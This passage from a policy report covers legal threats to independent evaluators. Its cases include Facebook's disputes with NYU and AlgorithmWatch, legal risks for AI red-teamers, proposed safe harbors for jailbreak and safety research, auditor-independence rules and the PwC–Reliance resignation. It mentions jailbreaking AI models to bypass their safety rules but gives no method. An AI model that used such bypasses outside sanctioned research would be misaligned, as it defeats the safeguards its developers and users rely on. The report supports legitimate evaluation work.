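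Good records also help honest complainants. If Linden miscounted, Northgate could point to the exact line and ask for a correction. MeetingTV has had to infer what went wrong from inconsistencies in Koi's report, and in May it asked for early discovery to keep evidence from disappearing. If Koi had published an ID number for the disputed extension, MeetingTV could have looked it up in January without hiring a lawyer.

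## Uninvited researchers and proposals for a legal safe harbor

Consumers Union could buy a Samurai and test it without asking Suzuki, but an uninvited researcher who tests an online service has to use the company's computers, usually through an account that the company can close. In 2021, Facebook used this control and a hint of legal action to disrupt one research project and end another without suing anyone.

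### Facebook's disputes with researchers

The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each ad. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook gave the project's leaders, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, 45 days to stop. They continued, and on August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts and the project's access to the platform.

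Facebook defended itself on privacy grounds. Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, wrote for the company that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and profile links, including those of people who had not installed it. He said Facebook had acted in line with its privacy program under an FTC order. That order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a researcher's quiz app harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, so the company had reason to be wary of data collection software built by academics. But ads show the names of the accounts that placed them, so any tool that copies ads will collect some information about people who did not install it.

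The FTC rejected the argument about its order within two days. Levine (2021), the agency's acting head of consumer protection, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, noting that Facebook had already acknowledged that the order did not require its action. Levine added that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The next day, the Office of Senator Warner (2021) released a letter asking Facebook which sections of the order, if any, had required it to disable the accounts.

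Levine's letter refuted the claim that Facebook had no choice, but it did not settle whether the extension was safe. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* accepted that the extension increased Facebook's risk under the order. The article pointed out that every other outside use of Facebook's data did too, including constant scraping for commercial gain, and asked why Facebook had singled out this project. Edelson said Facebook acted hours after her team told it that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing looks bad, but Facebook had already been objecting to the extension for a year.

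More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who relied on the project also lost access to Facebook data, according to a statement quoted by Flux (2021). Some of them were studying vaccine misinformation. Facebook had offered the NYU team its own data on how advertisers targeted users during the 2020 election. Clark called this data more comprehensive, but the team declined the offer. A company's own data is a poor substitute when researchers want to check whether its disclosures are complete. In December 2019, days before a British general election, almost half of the British ads in Facebook's public archive disappeared.

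That example comes from AlgorithmWatch (2021), a Berlin nonprofit that had its own dispute with Facebook. About 1,500 volunteers had installed its browser add-on, which copied their Instagram feeds so that researchers could study which pictures Instagram favored. The results suggested that Instagram favored pictures of certain kinds of bodies, and that politicians reached more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both findings and twice told AlgorithmWatch that the research was flawed, without saying how.

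At a meeting in May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the add-on broke Facebook's ban on automated data collection. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the problem. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had made no such threat and had looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy.

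Facebook also argued that the project broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because the feeds included pictures from people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival. Deletion addresses concerns about storage, but the GDPR also covers collection. The law permits some research without everyone's consent, so the outcome of a formal complaint would have been uncertain.

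On July 13, AlgorithmWatch ended the project and deleted the data, leaving only anonymized copies with its media partners, because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. C in the earlier inequality was the cost of a meeting, since Facebook got the same result as a successful lawsuit without filing anything.

The Knight First Amendment Institute and specialists at the law firm Ballard Spahr represented Edelson and McCoy in their personal capacities. This legal help may explain why they held out longer than AlgorithmWatch did, but the lawyers could not make Facebook restore their accounts.

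### Breaking the terms of service

Researchers who test AI models depend even more on their accounts, because a chatbot's answers, unlike most social media posts, are not publicly visible. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited many of the techniques that had exposed flaws in their models, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. A developer can sue for breach of contract if a researcher breaks its terms, but Judge Breyer's ruling in favor of CCDH suggests that the developer would struggle to recover losses caused by the published findings.

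Suspension is the more likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check whether each suspension was unfair. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator could closely reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning, and the lost subscription fees can quickly reach hundreds of dollars. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is partly his own account.

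The risk of suspension also affects which models people test. Researchers often chose Meta's Llama models because they could download them and run them without an account. A developer that suspends researchers aggressively may therefore look safer than its rivals because fewer people have tested its models.

### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the anti-hacking law that X invoked against CCDH, allows lawsuits and prosecutions against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the CFAA when he searched a license-plate database in exchange for a bribe, because he was allowed to use the database. Under that ruling, people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when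 they misuse parts they may enter. The Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

A researcher who gets a chatbot to write a scam email is using the same text box as every other customer, so a hacking claim against her would be weak. The claim would be much stronger if she borrowed someone else's login or manipulated the model into revealing other users' conversations. The law is unsettled for cases in between, and companies can exploit this. In 2024, defending itself against a copyright suit, OpenAI argued that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT to produce its evidence.

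Criminal charges became less likely in May 2022, when the U.S. Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. It also will not prosecute people solely for exceeding what a contract allows, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links this limit to *Van Buren*.

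The commitment on contracts may help AI testers more than the one on security research. Testing a model for racial bias does not obviously involve a "security flaw", and the tester has usually violated only the terms of service.

Defendants cannot rely on the policy in court, and it does not prevent civil suits, according to Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022). State prosecutors do not have to follow it, and the department can change it without asking Congress. The department has moved the announcement to its web archive, with a standard warning that archived pages may be outdated, but this does not mean it has withdrawn the policy.

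### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The bypass can be illegal even if the person copies nothing. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, even if the plaintiff proves no loss. In the earlier invented example, the evaluator Linden found a prompt that produced 30 scam emails in 100 attempts. If a court treated each email as a separate bypass of the model's safeguards, Linden could owe Northgate, the model's developer, between $6,000 and $75,000.

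Every three years, the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions. One already covers security research, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. His supporters wanted to extend it to other harmful outputs. Opponents argued the proposal was far too broad. Two groups that manage copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs warned that it could cover disc players, because manufacturers were building AI into them.

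The Office refused the exemption in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) did not object to the research but concluded that the testing did not appear to involve Section 1201, and that the obstacles were instead the platforms' terms of service and their power to enforce them. A lawyer for the opponents had told a hearing that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability."

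Linden could cite this reasoning if Northgate sued, but a judge would not have to accept it. The academics who supported the petition had told the Office that they "often bypass" safeguards with specially written prompts, and Northgate could quote that statement in response.

A new round began in 2026. In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office says it intends to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, which would protect security researchers until October 2030. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to file their first evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. An exemption for AI research would remove the threat of damages under Section 1201, but developers could still suspend the researchers' accounts.

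### Two promises

Developers' own terms create much of the risk, so Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily offer researchers a safe harbor. Developers would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research done under stated conditions, and not to cut off researchers' access because of it.

| | Legal safe harbor | Technical safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer promises | It will not sue or threaten to sue. It treats the testing as authorized and waives any terms that forbid it | It will make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and will restore accounts it wrongly suspended |
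| When someone judges good faith | After the research, and in court if necessary | Before the research, through an independent access review, or after a suspension, through an appeal |
| What it leaves out | The developer can still close the account | The developer can still sue |

Linden would need Northgate to promise both not to sue and to keep Linden's account open. If Northgate promised only not to sue, it could close the account after the first scam email, and Linden could not send the prompt another 100 times to find out whether the result was luck. If Northgate promised only to keep the account open, Linden could finish the test but might be afraid to publish the results.

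Anyone, whether an artist or a professor, can qualify for the protection by following its rules. Researchers must test only the systems the developer has listed and avoid disrupting them. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They must also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw, but some developers now release models so often that a successor may be out before the public can read about it.

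Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the developer not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for traditional security research. But each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so anyone whose findings embarrassed the company had little assurance of protection.

For account access, the proposal would let universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers instead of the developer. Each institution would use its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. That responsibility gives a university a reason to vet applicants carefully, but also to turn away the riskiest projects, which may be the most useful. A developer could also choose only friendly partners. A developer unwilling to share control over access could instead offer an appeals process with published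 criteria and reasons for each decision.

Longpre and other researchers went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standardized flaw reports and rules of engagement. They also asked developers to run disclosure programs that cover a broad range of flaws and include safe harbors, and proposed shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone affected by the flaw. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who warns only one developer may leave the rest exposed. Standard rules would also make good faith easier to judge, because a researcher could point to a checklist she had followed.

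### Adoption by 2026

OpenAI was the first to respond to the 2024 proposal, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) had pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but did not do the same for AI safety research.

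The most concrete step came on January 20, 2026, when HackerOne (2026), which runs disclosure programs for other organizations, launched a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop described it as an attempt to give AI researchers protections similar to those in the Justice Department's 2022 policy. HackerOne's safe harbor covers tests of unintended outputs and ways around safety rules, which many security safe harbors leave out.

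Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company that adopts the safe harbor should not decide by itself whether research was in good faith, which meets the main demand of the 2024 proposal. The company also cannot withdraw the protection retroactively, and only HackerOne's staff can switch the safe harbor off.

But each company has to opt in to the AI safe harbor, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research is on by default in new programs. Opting in also does not change which systems a program covers, so Northgate could display the badge on its program page and still exclude its most popular chatbot. Linden should check the list of covered systems before relying on the badge.

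HackerOne does not name anyone to settle disputes either. If Northgate claimed that Linden had acted in bad faith by sending too many prompts, the two would have to seek agreement and then consult "best practices and standards". If they still disagreed, a judge might have to decide. The promise would give Linden a much better defense, but Linden would still need a lawyer.

### Impostors

Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain protection by claiming to be researchers, because the safe harbor covers only people who followed its rules, and a court can check afterward whether they did. Someone who used the model's scam emails to steal from bank customers would not qualify, and fraud would remain illegal whatever the developer had promised.

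This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for suspensions, because a developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while someone may be misusing it. Suppose Northgate's software flags 1,000 accounts in a month for requesting malware, and 20 of them belong to researchers. If Northgate exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, many of the other 980 users would soon make the same claim.

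Northgate could instead suspend all 1,000 and offer an appeal. If the 20 researchers and 50 impostors appealed, a reviewer would have a manageable 70 cases to read. A deadline for decisions would limit the time researchers lose. Researchers who registered in advance would avoid the suspension, and most criminals would not want to submit their names and a research plan to a university. Registration is harder for freelancers, so a developer that offers it should also keep the appeal.

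### Actions by other people

A developer can promise only what it will do itself. The table shows how far Northgate's promise would help Linden against other people.

| Action against Linden | Effect of Northgate's promise |
|---|---|
| A bank sues because Linden published scam emails that used its name | Does not bind the bank, but Northgate could confirm that Linden acted in good faith |
| A prosecutor brings a hacking charge | Helps Linden argue that it had authorization |
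| A prosecutor brings charges over illegal images that Linden made a model generate | No protection, because a company cannot permit a crime |
| A user complains to a privacy regulator that Linden collected his data | No protection. The regulator can still investigate |
| A company suing Northgate subpoenas Linden's test logs | No protection |

The confirmation in the first row comes from the 2024 proposal's sample wording, which commits the developer to "make known" that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else brings legal action. This requires little of the developer and could help a judge dismiss a weak case early. Governments need to act on the problem of illegal images, and Longpre and colleagues recommend clear official guidelines for people who test whether models will produce such material, with a statutory safe harbor where appropriate.

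A safe harbor should not forbid developers from reporting researchers to regulators. If Linden left customers' private conversations on an unprotected server, Northgate might be the first to notice, and a privacy regulator ought to hear about it. A better rule would require Northgate to state in any complaint that it had authorized the testing, and to send Linden a copy. This would not weaken an honest complaint, and it would make a misleading one easier for the regulator to recognize.

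### Paying for a defense

An indemnity clause is a promise to cover another party's legal costs or damages. Longpre and colleagues describe their proposal as "indemnifying" safety research, but their model wording does not commit the developer to pay anyone's legal bills. Under that wording, Linden would have to pay its own lawyer if the bank sued.

Ordinary terms of service can also make researchers financially liable for claims against the company. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use required businesses and organizations to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from their use of its services. A nonprofit that tested ChatGPT through an ordinary account could therefore have owed OpenAI money if a third party had sued OpenAI over the test. Unlike a contracted evaluator, an uninvited researcher cannot try to negotiate such a clause away and must either accept it or not use the service.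 A safe harbor should therefore waive the indemnity clause as well as the ban on testing.

Liability insurance can cover claims by anyone. Media liability policies typically cover defamation, and professional liability policies cover mistakes in a firm's work. However, a policy may exclude breach of contract, deliberate rule-breaking or disputes that began before it took effect. A jailbreak that violates a developer's terms could fall under the first two exclusions.

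Suppose Linden buys a policy that pays up to $1 million, including legal fees, after Linden has paid the first $25,000 of each claim. At the invented prices for answering a subpoena, Linden would pay the full $9,000 for an objection letter. The insurer would pay $11,000 of a $36,000 motion to quash, if the policy covers subpoenas at all. A full lawsuit could exhaust the $1 million in about 40 days if it cost $750,000 a month, which is what Media Matters spent across its disputes.

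Insurance makes a strategic lawsuit less useful to whoever files it, without making it harder for an honest plaintiff to sue. Linden's $25,000 share and the prospect of a higher premium also give Linden a reason to check its work. But the insurer may want to settle when Linden would rather defend a correct finding, so Linden should look for a policy that lets it refuse a settlement. It should also buy the policy before any dispute starts, because the Midas Project says insurers turned it away after OpenAI's subpoena.

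A legal defense fund can help researchers who cannot get insurance. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which Google helped start in 2023, pays for lawyers when people face legal trouble over good-faith security research. A bias study might fall outside the fund's purpose, and a researcher in a dispute with Google might question where its money comes from. A fund for AI evaluators would be more credible if it had many donors and none could influence which cases it took.

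Evaluators could also finance a fund themselves. Suppose 100 of them each face a 2% chance per year of a lawsuit that costs $500,000 to defend. The fund would expect two lawsuits a year, so each member would pay $10,000 a year. Even if the lawsuits were independent, there would be a 5% chance of five or more in a year, costing at least $2.5 million, so the fund would need reserves. The actual chance would be higher, because one developer might sue several members over the same flaw.

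A legal defense fund can examine a case before paying for it and turn away a researcher who stole data or invented a result, so that honest plaintiffs don't face a well-financed defense of bad work. The fund would have to decide quickly, because a defendant in a US federal lawsuit normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

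## Suing a financial auditor to disqualify it

Insurance or a defense fund can pay a sued evaluator's lawyers, but a financial auditor may also have to stop work under its profession's rules when its client sues. A company that dislikes what its auditor is finding could therefore try to get rid of it by suing or credibly threatening to sue.

Firing the auditor is usually cheaper than suing it, but it can be conspicuous or difficult. A US public company has to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days that its auditor has left, and describe any recent disagreements. In India, a company needs a special vote of shareholders and the government's approval to remove an auditor before its term ends, but it needs neither if a threat makes the auditor resign.

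### Why a lawsuit affects independence

Suppose a company sues its auditor for missing an error in last year's accounts, and this year the auditor finds a similar error. Reporting it could help the company prove its case. The auditor might also go easy on the managers in the hope of a settlement, or treat them harshly because it resents them. The managers have a reason to withhold any document that could help the auditor's defense.

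The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the main ethics code for US accountants. The code requires "complete candor" between managers and auditors, and sets out how different legal disputes affect an auditor's independence (AICPA, 2024).

| Dispute | Does the auditor lose its independence? |
|---|---|
| The client's current managers sue over the quality of the audit | Yes |
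| They say they will sue over the audit, and the auditor concludes that they probably will | Yes |
| The auditor sues the current managers for fraud or deceit | Yes |
| The dispute is unrelated to the audit, such as a disagreement over a bill, and the amount is immaterial to both sides | No |
| Shareholders sue the company and its auditor together | Not by itself, but claims between the company and the auditor can change this |
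| An insurer sues the auditor in the client's name to recover a loss | Usually not, if the client has nothing to gain |

The first two rows do not depend on whether the company is right. In the earlier inequality, a client can get the benefit of the burden (D) even if its chance of winning (p) is zero. The code also sets no minimum claim for a lawsuit over the audit, but it tells auditors to assess how material any litigation is, so an auditor sued for $1 could try to argue that the claim was too small to matter.

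The rule limits who can use this tactic. A lawsuit by a rival or a campaigner does not disqualify an auditor, because neither has to give the auditor information.

The auditor decides whether a threatened lawsuit is probable. In an invented example from *The case of the anti-waxer* (Selcer, 2021), the president of a floor-polishing company angrily tells his auditor on the phone that he will sue over the 2020 audit. The auditor doesn't take him seriously until a certified letter arrives from the company's lawyer. Selcer concludes that the audit firm then loses its independence until the dispute is over, although the client has paid only for a lawyer's letter.

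The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, adopted the AICPA's independence rules as interim standards in 2003. Its *ET Section 100* contains an older version of the AICPA rule. An auditor facing an unacceptable threat to its independence should either withdraw or disclaim an opinion, meaning it states that it cannot give one. Withdrawing can mean resigning or suspending work until the dispute is resolved.

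Under both versions, the auditor generally regains its independence only when the dispute is finally resolved and no longer affects its relationship with the client. This can take years, as X's unfinished case against CCDH shows. An annual audit can't be delayed that long, so the auditor could lose the job even if the lawsuit is weak.

### The SEC and the international code

The SEC has its own independence rule for the auditors of public companies. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021), the rule is meant to ensure that they are independent "both in fact and in appearance". The SEC asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of objective and impartial judgment. The rule's specific restrictions cover matters such as financial interests, jobs and consulting work, but not litigation.

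The SEC considers, among other factors, whether a relationship gives the auditor and the client conflicting interests. A large claim over the audit almost certainly would, though this is an inference from the SEC's general test. The AICPA's rule addresses such a claim directly.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code that many countries use as a model. IESBA (2025) states that actual or likely litigation with a client creates self-interest and intimidation threats to an auditor's independence. An intimidation threat is the risk that pressure will deter an auditor from acting objectively.

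Unlike the AICPA's rule, the international code does not automatically disqualify an auditor whose client has sued it over the audit. Under the code, the firm should consider how large the dispute is and whether it concerns an earlier audit. If the client has sued one member of the audit team, the firm might remove that person. It might also ask a suitable reviewer to check the work. If no safeguard is enough, the firm must still withdraw from the audit.

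This flexibility makes a lawsuit less useful to a company that wants to end the audit. But a company that only wants to remove one stubborn partner could sue her personally, and the firm might replace her. An auditor that stays could also be too frightened to report what it finds, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

### PwC and the Reliance companies

Price Waterhouse & Co, an Indian affiliate of the accounting firm PwC, became the auditor of Reliance Capital and Reliance Home Finance, two finance companies in the group led by Anil Ambani, in 2017. During the audit for the year ending in March 2019, PwC questioned certain transactions and considered the companies' answers unsatisfactory. It then wrote to their managers and audit committees under an Indian law that requires auditors to report suspected fraud, first to the company and then to the government.

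PwC resigned from both audits on June 11, 2019, three years before its terms ended. In resignation letters quoted in BloombergQuint's *Reliance Capital, Home Finance*, PwC wrote that the companies had disputed the legality of its fraud letters, failed to call the required audit committee meetings and threatened it with civil and criminal proceedings. It said these actions "create an intimidation threat for us", using the international code's term. According to Firstpost, the companies' filings also quoted PwC saying that their actions had impaired its independence.

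The companies denied PwC's account. In Reliance Capital's *Media Statement* (2019), a spokesperson called PwC's observations "completely baseless and unjustified". The company said it had arranged an audit committee meeting for June 12, and that PwC resigned the day before. It also said it would have started legal proceedings only on legal advice and to protect its stakeholders. It thus denied having decided to sue, but didn't deny raising the possibility. PwC gave several reasons for resigning, so the threat alone may not have been enough.

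Reliance Capital's one potentially good argument was that PwC had itself certified the disputed transactions more than once. If PwC had done so, the company could reasonably ask why it had changed its mind, and perhaps complain about its earlier work. PwC declined to discuss the matter with BloombergQuint.

Reliance Home Finance replaced PwC as its auditor in less than three weeks. The dates come from *Order under Section 132(4) of the Companies Act 2013* (2024), issued by India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA).

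| Date (2019) | Event at Reliance Home Finance |
|---|---|
| June 3 | PwC reports suspected fraud to the government |
| June 11 | PwC resigns |
| June 28 | The board decides to appoint a small firm, Dhiraj & Dheeraj |
| July 1 | Dhiraj & Dheeraj accepts |
| July 2 | It asks PwC whether there is any objection |
| July 3 | It holds a planning meeting for the audit |
| July 5 | PwC replies that it does not object |

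The new auditor, Dhiraj & Dheeraj, should have contacted PwC before accepting the job. PwC had reported suspected fraud in loans of about 79 billion rupees (roughly $1.1 billion at the time), more than 40% of the company's total assets. Dhiraj & Dheeraj asked for a copy of the fraud report, but PwC refused, citing confidentiality. The firm then relied on a summary of PwC's concerns from the managers whose conduct PwC had questioned, and concluded that it had not come across any fraud.

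In April 2024 NFRA found Dhiraj & Dheeraj grossly negligent and fined it 10 million rupees (about $120,000). It also fined two partners and barred them from auditing companies for five and three years. PwC's refusal to share its report made the new auditor's job harder, but NFRA noted that PwC had pointed to an earlier letter explaining its suspicions. The letter was not in the new auditor's file.

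Reliance Capital's second auditor, Pathak HD & Associates, stayed after PwC left. The company asked Pathak to assess PwC's concerns within 15 days and said it was confident Pathak would find no irregularities. NFRA later called Pathak's audit "grossly negligent" and fined the firm 30 million rupees, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Indian Auditor Fined Over Work for Financial Firm That PwC Quit* (2024). Pathak and two of its accountants challenged the order in the Delhi High Court, Verdictum reported, so the penalty may not be final.

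These orders make it hard to dismiss PwC's concerns as baseless, although they are about the other auditors' work and are not fraud convictions. If the companies wanted less scrutiny, the threat was very effective, because they lost an auditor that was asking difficult questions and the firms that did its work instead asked too few, according to the regulator.

PwC's report to the government still had an effect after PwC resigned. NFRA (2024) began examining the Reliance Capital audit after a government official told it about the report and the resignation. According to BCAJ, India's Supreme Court has since held that an auditor who resigns without reporting suspected fraud can still face the same legal consequences as one who stays. This gives auditors a reason to report before they resign, so a company gains less by driving its auditor out. But NFRA's orders came almost five years after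 PwC left, too late to help anyone who had relied on the 2019 accounts.

### The ban on coercing auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 303 forbids a public company's officers and directors, and people acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor in order to make the company's financial statements materially misleading. Under the SEC's rule, a person can be liable even without that purpose if they should have known their actions could have this result.

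When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, its examples included bribes, blackmail and threats to cancel the auditor's contract over an accounting disagreement. Threats to sue were not among them, but the list was not exhaustive. A finance director who threatened to sue an auditor unless it signed the accounts would probably violate the ban if the accounts were misleading. A company that sued its auditor for carelessly missing a theft would not, because it would be seeking compensation for a real loss.

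This ban doesn't prevent a company from bringing an honest claim against its auditor, because it depends on the purpose of the pressure rather than on whether the company sues. That purpose is hard to prove when the company's lawyers have sent a politely worded letter alleging professional negligence. Only the SEC can bring a civil case under Section 303, so an auditor threatened by its client has to persuade the SEC to act, and the audit may be over by the time it does.

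### Confidential discipline

Sarbanes-Oxley also protects auditors from publicity about unproven charges. Section 105 requires the PCAOB to keep its investigations confidential. Its disciplinary hearings are private too, unless the board finds good cause to open them and the parties agree. If a sanction is stayed during an appeal to the SEC, the board publishes it only after the stay ends.

PCAOB investigations are confidential, so a company cannot point to an open case when it tells investors to distrust its auditor. This reduces the part of D that comes from official publicity. The company can still tell the press that it has complained, but the board will not confirm an investigation.

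The secrecy also protects bad auditors. PCAOB officials have asked Congress to end it, citing the audit firm Gately & Associates, which issued another 29 audit reports on public companies while a disciplinary case against it was under way. Investors had no way to know about the charges. The officials also argued that secrecy encourages guilty firms to drag out their cases, because delay keeps their clients from finding out. The SEC's disciplinary cases against accountants have generally been public since 1988.

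A reasonable compromise would keep complaints and investigations private, but publish formal charges once officials have found enough evidence to bring them. Baseless complaints would stay private, while investors would know about the charges against a firm like Gately if it kept signing reports. Public charges that later failed would still harm some auditors, but those charges would at least have passed an official's review.

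In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. In June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and Congress dropped it. The board was still operating in early 2026, under a new chair appointed by the SEC.

### Why suing a judge does not remove the judge

Judges also have to be impartial, but a litigant generally cannot remove one by suing. Federal law requires judges to step aside if people might reasonably question their impartiality, but appeals courts have held that a party's lawsuit against the judge is not enough by itself. In *United States v. Studley* (1986), the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to a defendant who had sued the judge in her tax case. Without the rule, any litigant could reject a judge by paying the fee to file a lawsuit.

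The AICPA could not copy this rule unchanged, because judges have two advantages that auditors lack. Judges are immune from lawsuits for damages over their judicial decisions, so a litigant's claim rarely puts their money at risk, while an auditor could owe its client millions of dollars. Judges can also order people to produce documents and punish those who refuse. An auditor may learn very little if its client stops cooperating.

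Misconduct complaints against federal judges follow a separate procedure under the Judicial Conduct and Disability Act of 1980. Anyone can file a complaint. The chief judge of the regional appeals court reads it first and can dismiss it if it is frivolous, lacks evidence or merely attacks a ruling. For example, a complaint that a judge misread a contract fails at this stage, even if the error was serious, but a complaint that the judge took a bribe to rule for one side can go ahead because it alleges misconduct.

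If someone keeps filing repetitive, harassing or frivolous complaints, the regional judicial council that oversees this system can limit or prohibit further ones after giving the person a chance to respond in writing. If many people file nearly identical complaints as part of a campaign, the council can tell the clerk to accept only a certain number.

Screening sometimes fails honest complainants. In 2006 a committee led by Supreme Court Justice Stephen Breyer reviewed how judges had handled complaints against their colleagues. It estimated that courts had mishandled only 2% to 3% of all complaints, but it found problems in five of the 17 high-profile cases it examined.

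Dismissing complaints about a judge's rulings is fair because a litigant who thinks a ruling is wrong can appeal. AB 1405 provides no appeal against an AI auditor's findings, so California would need to create one before it could safely dismiss complaints about those findings.

### A developer sues its AI auditor

Accounting firms can satisfy AB 1405's independence rules by following professional standards such as the AICPA code, according to CalMatters' text of the law. Other registered auditors are subject to the law's general test, which covers any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" likely to impair their objectivity. The law does not mention litigation.

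Suppose a developer called Northgate hires an accounting firm called Harrow for a ten-week audit of its safety framework. After six weeks, Harrow tells Northgate that it will report a serious gap in the monitoring of AI agents. Northgate's lawyer replies that the company will sue Harrow by Friday for negligent audit work.

If Harrow concludes that the lawsuit is probable, it is no longer independent under the AICPA code. It then cannot rely on the accountants' route in AB 1405 and will probably have to withdraw or disclaim its conclusions. Northgate has lost six weeks and the fees it paid, but it has avoided a critical report. It can look for a more agreeable auditor or, if no other law requires the audit, drop it.

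If Northgate had instead hired Alder, the 12-person firm from the earlier example, the general test would apply because Alder is not an accounting firm. Northgate could argue that Alder's wish to defeat the claim is an "other interest" that impairs its objectivity. Alder could answer that a client should not be able to create a conflict of interest by sending a letter. Both arguments are plausible, and no court has ruled on the question.

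| Question | Harrow, an accounting firm | Alder, another registered auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Which test applies? | **Settled by the statute:** the AICPA code and other professional standards | **Settled by the statute:** the general test of interests and relationships |
| Does a probable lawsuit over the audit end its independence? | **Settled by the code:** yes | **Inference:** a large claim might, but an empty threat should not |
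| Does a small billing dispute? | **Settled by the code:** no, if it is immaterial and unrelated to the audit | **Inference:** probably not |
| Does Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbid the threat? | **Inference:** almost certainly not, because this is not an audit of financial statements | **Inference:** the same |
| Can the state agency change the independence test by regulation? | **Inference:** probably not, because AB 1405 deems accountants to satisfy any standards the agency adds | **Settled by the statute:** the agency can add standards of conduct |

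Alder's position is better but less certain, and Northgate could exploit the uncertainty. After suing, Northgate could have an employee report Alder to the state for continuing an audit without being independent. Alder would have a chance to fix the problem before being removed, but it could not end the lawsuit by itself. It could contest the removal, settle with Northgate, or give Northgate what it wanted by stopping the audit.

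The agency could reduce this risk with a regulation stating that a client's lawsuit does not by itself disqualify an auditor. It could borrow from the international code and let Alder continue if a reviewer outside the dispute checked the work. Northgate could still sue immediately over a real grievance, such as Alder leaking its source code, and could ask a judge to stop Alder from seeing anything else. The regulation would probably not help Harrow. To help Harrow, the AICPA would have to change its code or the legislature would have to change AB 1405.

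Neither firm could force Northgate to cooperate. AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access and does not prohibit clients from pressuring them. Illinois's law does give auditors a right of access, so it may work better in this respect.

California could also copy the Indian rule that preserved PwC's suspicions. AB 1405 has no procedure for an auditor that leaves before finishing. If Harrow and Alder had to send the state a short account of their unresolved findings when they left, Northgate would gain much less by driving them out. The state would have to keep these accounts confidential at first and let Northgate respond, since an unfinished audit may contain mistakes that the auditor would have corrected.

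## Repeated complaints and how authorities screen them

A client can end its financial auditor's independence with one lawsuit. A professional who faces complaints to a licensing board usually keeps working, but may have to answer one complaint after another. Psychologists who advise courts on child custody have faced repeated complaints for decades.

### Complaints against custody evaluators

In a disputed divorce, a judge can appoint a psychologist to interview the parents and children, test them and recommend where the children should live. A parent who loses custody can then report the psychologist to the state board that licenses psychologists. That parent may well have a grudge, but may also know exactly what the psychologist got wrong, because they sat through the interviews.

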